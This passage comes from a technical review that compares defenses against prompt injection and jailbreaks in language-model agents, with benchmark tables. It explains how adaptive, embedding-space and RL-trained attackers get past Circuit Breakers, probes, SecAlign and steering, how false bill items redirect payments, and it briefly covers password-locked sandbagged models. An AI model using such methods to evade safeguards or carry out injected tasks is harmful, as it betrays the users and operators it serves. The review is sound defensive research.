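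The researchers also tested agents, using 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment, that the model could carry out by calling functions. When they forced the model to begin its reply with a function call, Circuit Breakers reduced compliance by more than 80% and hardly changed the model's ordinary function calling. But the harmful requests all came from the user, not from instructions hidden in retrieved text.

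That difference matters because Circuit Breakers needs examples of content that the model should never produce. Zou and colleagues point out that their method wouldn't protect an image classifier, since no label is harmful in itself. Many injected tasks aren't harmful in themselves either. The tool call to forward an email may be identical whether the user requested it or the instruction came from the email, but it is a security breach only in the second case. Training the model to break down whenever it forwards an email would make it useless as an email agent.

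### How attackers got past Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues tested an embedding-space attack as a worst case. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests with the defended Mistral model, compared with 92.1% with the original, and on 9.6% with the defended Llama model, compared with 80.4%. Those low success rates should have raised doubts about the attack, because the failure of an unlimited attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs.

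Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three simple changes to the attack. Two of them raised its success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. The third, collecting 20 responses to each request and counting the attack as successful if any was harmful, raised it to 100% on both. The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without Circuit Breakers. These results show that the original figures were much too low, but not whether Circuit Breakers helps against an attacker limited to text. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks unrealistic for proprietary models and recommend them as a sanity check.

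Bailey and colleagues found a single set of input vectors that jailbroke the defended Llama model on 95% of the harmful requests in their test set. They then trained probes on this model's activations. Although they had optimized the vectors only to produce harmful answers, the attack also evaded many of the probes. An anomaly detector that read the prompt still caught it, and so did probes that read the model's answer, though with much lower scores. When Bailey and colleagues targeted the probes as well, they could fool all of them and still jailbreak the model more than 75% of the time.

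Their explanation is that Circuit Breakers builds a kind of harmfulness detector into the model's weights. The disruption starts only if the activations look harmful, so an input that makes them look harmless avoids the disruption and also fools separate probes. If this is right, Circuit Breakers has the same basic weakness as a probe. Zou and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They trained a small neural-network probe on the same data and stopped the answer whenever it detected harmful activations. Across five tests on Mistral, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with the probe and 11.2% with Circuit Breakers. On Llama, the rates were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attacker in that comparison didn't know about the probe.

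In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench with a reinforcement-learning attacker that writes ordinary text. For hosted models, this result matters more than the embedding-space results, because customers can send text but not input vectors. Protection against embedding-space attacks adds little for open-weight models, because anyone running one can also retrain it to remove the defense.

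The attacker had advantages that an ordinary customer might lack, though none required access to the model's weights. Its score during training depended partly on the defended model's output probabilities, which not every provider returns. It also had the method section of the Circuit Breakers paper, and it could make 32 series of five attempts at each request.

Rerouting also seems to hide an ability without removing it, so a more flexible attacker could still reach it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that answer questions well only when the prompt contains a password. Without rerouting, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. With rerouting, the same edit recovered none of it, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But the model still answered almost as well as before when given the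 password, and removing the weights that rerouting had added undid its effect.

### Latent adversarial training and unlearning

Latent adversarial training applies adversarial training to a model's activations. An algorithm searches for changes to the activations that cause bad behavior, and the model learns to behave well despite them. This might seem more promising than Circuit Breakers, since adversarial training was the one image defense that partly held up.

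Bailey and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way and found much the same pattern. Embedding-space attacks could jailbreak the model while evading probes, and some attacks evaded probes even though they were aimed only at jailbreaking it. But the comparison with images is not quite fair, because the image attackers could make only small changes, while this attacker could set the input vectors to anything. The tests also covered only harmful requests, so it is unclear how well latent adversarial training would protect an agent from an injected email.

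Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Circuit Breakers grew out of an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the activations for hazardous topics toward a fixed random direction. Nasr and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 as evidence that attackers regularly break unlearning methods, though not all of those methods act on activations. Even perfect unlearning would do little against prompt injection, because a model can forward a private email to an attacker without any dangerous knowledge.

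### Matching an attacked prompt to a clean one

A defense against prompt injection can't easily define a set of harmful states, but it can use the model's own behavior without an attack as a target. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, do this with a method that Irpan and colleagues had introduced in 2025 for other kinds of attack. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works in three steps:

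1. Take a clean prompt, made up of a task and some data, and make a copy with an instruction injected into the data.
2. Run the original model on the clean prompt and save its activations at the last few tokens before it starts to respond.
3. Run the model in training on the attacked prompt, and penalize any difference between its activations at those tokens and the saved ones.

The loss is:

L_ACT = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_new(attacked)[ℓ, t] − h_original(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²

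The sums run over every layer ℓ and every token t in the ending that both prompts share. This ending is usually about six tokens long, mostly markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. A second term applies the same loss to ordinary prompts paired with themselves, to change the model's normal behavior as little as possible.

Circuit Breakers pushes activations away from a state the defender considers harmful. ACT pulls them toward the state the model would have been in without the attack, so the defender doesn't have to decide which actions are harmful.

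Shah and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which has the same aim but trains on outputs. In BCT, the original model writes a response to the clean prompt, and the model in training learns to write the same response to the attacked prompt. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so each response can be thousands of tokens long. ACT needs no written response, and its loss covers only the few tokens before the reasoning starts.

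Matching representations at only the six shared tokens could also be a weakness. The model can still attend to the injected text when it writes later tokens, so even a perfect match at those six wouldn't guarantee that it ignores the injection for the rest of its response.

### What a trained attacker achieved

Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models with ACT and BCT, using the same 500 attacked prompts and 500 ordinary prompts for both methods. They tested the trained models first against fixed attacks and then against an adaptive attacker.

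The adaptive attacker was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and black-box access to the target. It was trained by reinforcement learning, separately against each version of each model, to make the target's response begin with a set word. It then wrote eight attacks for each of 108 new tasks, and a task counted as broken if any of the eight worked.

The table shows attack success on AlpacaFarm, the set of short tasks used in both tests. The fixed-attack figures average four kinds of attack, while the adaptive-attack figures use the best of eight tries.

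| Model | Fixed attacks: no defense | Fixed attacks: ACT | Fixed attacks: BCT | Adaptive attacker: no defense | Adaptive attacker: ACT | Adaptive attacker: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
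| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

(A second table in the paper gives slightly different adaptive results for two models: 100% for both defenses on Gemma, and 41.7% for BCT on Phi-4.)

On three of the models (the two Qwen models and Gemma), fixed attacks against ACT succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on AlpacaFarm and two other benchmarks. But the adaptive attacker succeeded on most of the tasks for each of these models, and on nearly every task for Gemma.

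ACT still did better than BCT on four of the five models. The gap was largest on Qwen3-8B, where the 95% intervals were 49.8% to 68.1% for ACT and 88.4% to 97.4% for BCT. On Gemma, the difference was too small to be meaningful.

Both defenses somewhat reduced performance when there was no attack. The next table shows accuracy on simple classification tasks without injections and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

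| Model | Classification: no defense | Classification: ACT | Classification: BCT | MMLU: no defense | MMLU: ACT | MMLU: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 78.2% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 69.6% | 66.8% | 6.7% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88.8% | 72.1% | 86.0% | 83.1% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
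| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |

These losses make some of the security results less impressive. BCT beat ACT on Phi-4, but the BCT model could hardly do the classification tasks. ACT's lowest attack success rate, 37.0% on gpt-oss-20b, has a similar problem. Shah and colleagues also recorded whether the model completed the user's task without being hijacked in at least one of the eight tries. gpt-oss-20b did so on only 39.8% of tasks with ACT, compared with 68.5% with BCT. Successful attacks can account for at most 37.0% of the 60.2% of tasks where the ACT model failed, measured as a share of all tasks. On at least 23% of tasks, it neither followed the attacker's instructions nor completed the user's task in any of the eight tries. Some of ACT's advantage on this model probably came from the model following fewer instructions of any kind.

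The results on Qwen3-8B are the best evidence for ACT. The ACT model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks barely changed, and under attack it completed slightly more of the users' tasks than the BCT model did.

Shah and colleagues also compared ACT with two other defenses on Qwen3-8B, using fixed attacks only. On AlpacaFarm, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against ACT, 50.2% against PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injections, and 56.5% against SecAlign. The comparison was unfair to both alternatives, because PromptArmor relied on Qwen3-8B itself to spot injections and SecAlign was not designed for reasoning models.

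### Was the attacker strong enough?

ACT doesn't solve prompt injection. A small attacker with no access to the weights still broke at least 37% of the tasks on every model, and a better attacker could only raise these figures.

The attacker was probably too weak to show how much protection ACT gives. The clearest evidence is from gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded on about 72 of 208 tasks (35%), even though those tasks included the 100 it had trained on. The four fixed attacks succeeded on an average of 39.3% of the same tasks, so trying all four would have succeeded on at least that many. An attack tailored to a defense should do better than a handful of standard ones.

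The attacker was also limited to adding text after the data. Its instructions didn't mention ACT, so it could adapt only by trial and error, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a description of each defense.

An attacker who automates the attack can also make many more than eight tries. If every try on a task were independent, 32 tries would raise the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 37% to 84%. The real figure would be below 84% because tries on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in Russinovich's tests of CounterSteer, but it would almost certainly be above 37%.

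Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test white-box attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes one with a similar goal, making the model write a specific word. Against a Llama-3 model defended with SecAlign, it succeeded on 20% of examples, and on 57.5% when the attacker could use slightly more text. A gradient-based test of ACT at a single attacker budget could therefore be misleading too.

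The tests also didn't cover agents. An attack could count as successful even if the model then did the user's task, and the injected task was about as easy as possible. An attacker who needs an agent to find a document and send it somewhere might succeed less often. But an agent reads many tool results over many turns, which might help the attacker, since ACT was trained only on single prompts.

### Why ACT did better against jailbreaks

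Shah and colleagues also trained separate versions of the five models to resist jailbreaks, pairing each harmful request with a disguised version of it. The adaptive attacker in this test was larger, with 7 billion parameters. It had 40 tries at each request and could read the target model's earlier replies. ACT reduced its success rate from 88% to 100% without a defense to between 0% and 1% on three of the models, 14% on Qwen3-1.7B and 33% on Gemma.

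A stronger attacker did worse, so ACT probably suits jailbreaks better than injections. This may be because nearly all the clean prompts in the jailbreak training lead to a refusal, so the model only has to learn to move disguised requests toward a state it already has. With prompt injection, the right state depends on the user's task and differs for every prompt.

The researchers found some support for the first half of this explanation. They averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's to get a single direction at each layer. On Qwen3-8B, adding this direction made the original model refuse all the jailbreaks, along with 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the ACT model reduced its refusals from about 96% to 1%. The effect was also strong on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models. An attacker with a copy of the weights could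 use such a direction to remove the defense, but an attacker who can only send emails to the model could not. The researchers did not report the same experiment for prompt injection, so it is unclear whether ACT's defense there also depends on a single direction at each layer.

### Marking data before the first layer

A related approach gives the model a reliable signal of where each token came from. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before it enters the first layer. The rotation swaps the coordinates in pairs and changes one sign in each pair:

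(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

In ASIDE, the software around the model decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation of those tokens by writing fake markers in an email. The model then goes through ordinary training on instructions and answers, with no examples of attacks. ASIDE changes how the model represents untrusted text, but it isn't representation training in the strict sense because its loss is computed on the answers.

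A linear probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layer on, whereas in ordinary models this took several layers. Zverev and colleagues also showed that the rotation affects behavior. When they gave injected tokens the unrotated vectors that instructions normally get, the model followed almost twice as many injections.

Even so, the models often obeyed text that was clearly marked as data. On one benchmark of indirect injections, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate across six models from 45.6% to 28.1%. With ASIDE, the rate was 8.1% on Qwen3 8B but 43.7% on Llama 2 7B, where it had hardly improved. On another benchmark, the average fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. Marking the source of text clearly helps only if the model learns to act on the marking, and ordinary training seems to teach this unevenly.

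Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on fixed benchmarks, with no attacks optimized against it. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) later compared ASIDE with its own method, which annotates tokens without changing the model's weights, but also used fixed attacks. On 165 direct injections against Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE reduced attack success from 49.9% to 36.6%, while the paper's method reduced it from 50.9% to 8.5%. An attacker can't undo ASIDE's rotation, but could still look for wording that the model obeys despite it.

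Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, mark the source of each token and also restrict what the model can do with it. They sort tokens into four groups: the developer's instructions, the model's own text, the user's messages and outside content. Each group has a learned vector, which the model adds to its tokens at the input. A further learned number changes how much attention one token pays to another:

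attention score = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two tokens, d is their dimension, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the tokens' groups. The term b is strongly negative when the model's own text attends to outside content and close to zero for permitted sources. The restriction applies at every layer, so it can act while the model writes its response, a stage that ACT's loss doesn't cover. But a model has to attend to an email to summarize it, so the restriction must weaken the email's influence as an instruction without making the email unreadable.

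Zhang and colleagues report near-zero attack success on four sets of indirect injections, and say the model stayed about as useful as the original. They also report that their design withstood white-box attacks optimized against it. That test is harder than the one Zverev and colleagues gave ASIDE, but Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves. Zou and colleagues also ran their own embedding-space attack on Circuit Breakers, and the results made that defense look robust at first.

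## How do activation-space defenses compare with other defenses under the same attacks?

To tell whether steering is a better choice than a text filter or a limit on the agent's tools, researchers have to test every defense on the same tasks against the same attacker. CounterSteer's results alone don't provide that comparison. Many researchers take their tasks from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. AutoDojo, from June 2026, adds an attacker that revises its injections.

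### From a fixed attack to one that adapts

AgentDojo tests an agent in a simulated bank, workplace, Slack or travel service. The agent works through a user's request step by step, making tool calls that change the simulated accounts, and something it reads along the way contains an injection. One program then checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether it did the attacker's. Pairing user tasks with injected tasks gives 629 cases. The standard attack fills in one hand-written template, so a filter can score well just by recognizing the template.

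*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the template with a language model that rewrites each injection over six rounds and tests every version on the live, defended agent. After each test, the model receives only the number of user requests for which the agent carried out the injected task. It has no access to the requests themselves and has only general information about the kinds of defense in use, not which one is running. An attacker who knew the exact defense might do better.

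They tested ten defenses on 389 AgentDojo cases. None of the ten reads or edits activations. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defense | How it works | Injected tasks completed, standard attack | Injected tasks completed, AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
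| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes instructions from the text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
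| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let through 28% of AutoDojo's attacks. The four defenses that control the agent's actions, shown in the last four rows, held up much better.

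AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the standard attack because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. Results again depended on the agent's model. With no defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 0.3% of the injected tasks under the standard attack and 1.8% under AutoDojo.

When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker more feedback, including why each attempt had failed and PIGuard's score, its success rate against PIGuard fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had started writing text that got past the filter but no longer worked on the agent. This resembles the loss of accuracy that Bailey and colleagues measured when attackers evaded probes.

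Attacks also succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the text the agent read. Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases built on four requests. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the same pattern appeared in two of the three groups of tasks.

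### CounterSteer and its rivals against AutoDojo

Russinovich ran AutoDojo's attacker, also for six rounds, against CounterSteer and other defenses. The attack figures below are averages over 36 combinations of task area, attacker's goal and injection location. "Work kept" is the number of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the defended model completed, as a share of the number the undefended model completed.

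| Defense | Attack success, gpt-oss-20b | Work kept, gpt-oss-20b | Attack success, Qwen3-30B | Work kept, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 100% | 73.0% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 90.6% | 18.8% | 94.1% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 78.0% | 41.1% | 100% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 88.7% | 55.8% | Not reported |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | 90.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 58.2% | 36.0% | 62.7% |
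| Protect AI | 14.6% | 47.2% | Not tested | 54.9% |
| PromptGuard | 52.7% | 100% | 67.0% | 100% |
| Reminder | 47.3% | 88.7% | Not tested | 96.1% |
| Prompt sandwich | 48.9% | 88.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 58.5% | 92.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

CachePrune, the other defense here that edits the model's internal state, removes parts of the stored keys and values that later tokens use to attend to earlier ones.

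Five defenses scored between 14% and 18% on gpt-oss-20b, too close to rank from 36 combinations. They differed in how much of the agent's work they preserved. PIGuard and the Protect AI filter deleted more than half of all harmless tool messages. AGRI, which inserts a warning when a probe fires, preserved 78% of the agent's work but made its input about ten times longer, because the warnings led the model to reread its material. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but it stopped far fewer attacks than CounterSteer did.

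In the AgentDojo test, PromptGuard never deleted a harmless message, so it didn't hurt the agent's performance when there was no attack. But when it detected an injection, it deleted the whole message. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 31.1% of users' tasks with PromptGuard, 55.1% with no defense and 71.6% with CounterSteer.

CounterSteer lowered AutoDojo's success rate much less on Llama-3.1-8B than on the other two models, from 37.7% to 30.7%. CachePrune lowered it to 25.2%. Russinovich reasonably considers the undefended rate on Llama-3.1-8B too low to separate the defenses, but the large reductions on the other two models still may not carry over to every model.

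He also designed CounterSteer, ran the whole comparison, trained the SecAlign model himself and wrote his own versions of AGRI and CachePrune from their published descriptions. His version of CachePrune cut attack success from 51% to 1% in the setting its designers used, so he doesn't seem to have handicapped it there. But he tried at least 16 directions and 16 doses while developing CounterSteer for gpt-oss-20b, and his versions of AGRI and CachePrune are unlikely to have had that much tuning. He couldn't get a valid result for ARGUS and didn't run ICON. The comparison also leaves out activation detectors such as TaskTracker, concept erasure and ACT.

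For CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, 84% of the attacker's success came from the four fixed attacks that each search started with. Six rounds of rewriting added less than three percentage points. Much of the remaining attack success was in banking, where attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time with CounterSteer, 47% with SecAlign and 85.0% with no defense. Users in those tasks ask the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker can add a false item to it. The injected text then contains no command for a filter to catch or for steering to weaken.

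### SecAlign and the importance of the attacker

SecAlign is the closest competitor that keeps most of the agent's work, and it never looks at activations. Developers show the model an input containing an injection together with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection. Russinovich's version uses direct preference optimization, whose standard loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

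- x is the input, y₊ is the answer that does the user's task and y₋ is the answer that follows the injection.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from the original model.
- σ is the function that TaskTracker's probes use to turn any number into a score between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the training responds to a given change in those probabilities.

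The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Any internal change that has this effect will lower the loss, whereas ACT and Circuit Breakers set targets for the activations themselves.

SecAlign resisted parameter manipulation far better than CounterSteer. Russinovich's search over 24 wordings succeeded on 13 of 18 samples with CounterSteer but on only 1 of 18 with SecAlign (95% interval 1% to 26%). That one success was doubtful because, although the attacker's address ended up in the message's recipient field, the model had quoted the poisoned text without adopting it in its reasoning.

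Meta SecAlign, a later version of the method with publicly released models, also looks strong against the standard attack, but Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against one of these models from 2% to 96%. According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), Meta SecAlign's developers varied where the injections appeared in the training text and used answers the model had written itself. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that the training lowered the standard attack's success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% on Qwen3.6-27B, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

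| | SecAlign, tested by Russinovich | Meta SecAlign, tested by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-20b, retrained for the comparison | A released model from the Llama 3 family |
| Attacker's goal | Change one argument in a legitimate tool call | Make the agent carry out an injected AgentDojo task |
| Attacker | 24 preset wordings, never revised | A program that kept revising its most promising attacks |
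| Overlap with training | The defense had trained on the same families of wording | The program wrote new attacks |
| Result | 1 of 18 samples | 96% |

The different attackers are the most likely cause of the different results, but this is not certain because the models and goals also differ. *PISmith* (2026) held the defended model fixed and changed only the attacker. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, three search methods succeeded in an average of 11% to 21% of single tries. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning on 100 examples from one of the 13 benchmarks succeeded in 87% of single tries, and in every case within ten tries. With white-box access, the AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* also reached a 100% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

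An attack's strength also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. When Ma and colleagues gave PISmith's attacker only as many tries as AutoDojo used, it was much weaker than when they trained it on its full schedule.

Testing on small models can hide differences between defenses, because a model that can't operate its tools also can't carry out injected instructions that require them. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks in its AgentDojo setup, and no attack succeeded on the model with or without Meta SecAlign.

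SecAlign's result on parameter manipulation is good evidence of how it handles wordings like those in its training, but weak evidence of how it handles others. CounterSteer hasn't been tested against an attacker as strong as the one Nasr and colleagues used. Its success rate under AutoDojo was close to SecAlign's, and nothing in the published tests suggests it would do much better against a longer search than Meta SecAlign did.

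### What steering costs

Steering adds almost nothing to running time. On gpt-oss-20b, reading a poisoned prompt took 0.181 seconds with CounterSteer and 0.182 seconds without it. However, steering does lower the quality of the agent's work.

In Russinovich's main AgentDojo runs, which are separate from the comparison above, the five steered models completed 92.9% to 100% as many ordinary tasks as they did without steering. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 94.4% when he ignored the unusual space and dash characters that AgentDojo's checker treats as errors, and 85.2% when he counted them. On AgentDyn's harder tasks, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its normal performance.

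Lowering the dose doesn't fully solve the problem, because no dose that clearly reduced attacks on gpt-oss-20b preserved more than 95% of its performance on ordinary tasks. In an earlier test, two random vectors of the same size did at least as much damage as the fitted one, so much of the damage seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

Russinovich also put ordinary test questions inside tool results, where the edit applies, to see how well gpt-oss-20b could reason about steered text.

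| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval (following detailed instructions) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The drop on IFEval is arguably what a defender wants, since the instructions were in a tool result, but the drop on MMLU is a real loss. The model did as well as before when the correct answer was listed first, and 9 to 12 percentage points worse when it came later. An agent that compares hotels or job applicants from retrieved pages might have similar trouble, so its operator should test such tasks before turning steering on.

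Defenses that retrain the model can also make it worse at handling retrieved text. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model obeys an inserted question, treats it as data, or drops it. In a translation, for example, the question should appear translated, not answered or missing. Meta SecAlign reduced the share of inserted questions that Llama 3.1 8B obeyed from 49.1% to 0.7%, but the share it dropped rose from 7.7% to 26.1%. ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens, reduced the share obeyed to 5.7% and raised the share dropped to 24.7%. An ordinary attack success rate counts a dropped question as a success for the defense. Hermon and colleagues used fixed attacks and didn't test steering.

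They also worked out when dropping a suspicious passage makes sense. If p is the probability that the passage is malicious, a system should drop it when:

p > C_drop / (C_drop + C_hijack)

C_drop is the harm from losing a harmless passage, and C_hijack is the harm from obeying a malicious one. If a hijacked payment does 99 times as much harm as a missing sentence, the agent should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. For a translator, where losing a passage does 99 times as much harm as obeying a malicious one, the threshold is 99%, so a defense with one fixed setting can't suit both.

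Steering also needs access to the model's internals and a new vector for each model. Producing each vector took Russinovich between one and about two and a half hours of computing, before any testing. Retraining needs access to the weights. Text filters and controls on tool calls work without access to internals or weights, and Ma and colleagues tested theirs on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

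### Why controls outside the model catch other attacks

CounterSteer only partly prevents parameter manipulation. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a report to a colleague, and a retrieved email might casually mention a new address for that colleague. The agent then picks the right tool and report but uses the attacker's address.

ROPE runs outside the model and makes a simpler check. It records where each sensitive argument, such as an address, came from, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user or a source the user named. It doesn't have to recognize an attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. Russinovich recommends using ROPE alongside CounterSteer, though he hasn't tested them together.

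CaMeL goes further. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. CaMeL's software then checks each tool call against rules about where its arguments came from.

Progent and DRIFT limit which actions the agent can take. Progent turns the user's request into a policy that ordinary code enforces, and a language model updates the policy as the task proceeds. DRIFT plans the expected tool calls and asks a language model to judge departures from the plan. An attacker can fool that judge like any other text filter. This may be why AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all five models, though the rate stayed at 9% or less.

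Banking is a useful test because false bill items got past both CounterSteer and SecAlign. In the banking tests, AutoDojo never succeeded against CaMeL on any of five models, or against ROPE on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini completed 8 of the 16 ordinary tasks with ROPE and 9 without it. The comparison with CounterSteer is indirect because Russinovich used other models.

Origin checks have trouble when the correct value also comes from untrusted text. If a user says to pay the bill in a file, the genuine account number is in that file. A strict rule blocks the real payment along with the false one, and a lenient rule allows both. Whoever writes the rules has to settle such cases in advance, and the rules can prevent models from completing ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 38.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo,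 but with it both tested models completed less than 7% of AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% undefended, and only 2.9% of attacks succeeded.

None of this shows that such controls withstand a determined attacker. AutoDojo's attacker didn't know the controls' rules, so it couldn't deliberately look for harmful actions they allowed. Ma and colleagues developed attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, and say their figures are therefore lower bounds. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks were stronger, tested no defense of this kind.

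A separate small test in 2026 tried an adaptive attack against Progent, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs, and a hand-written attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers describe this as one result from a weak model and a single black-box template, and they haven't yet tried optimized white-box attacks. They say the result is consistent with the idea that rules enforced outside the model are harder to get around than detectors, but doesn't establish it.
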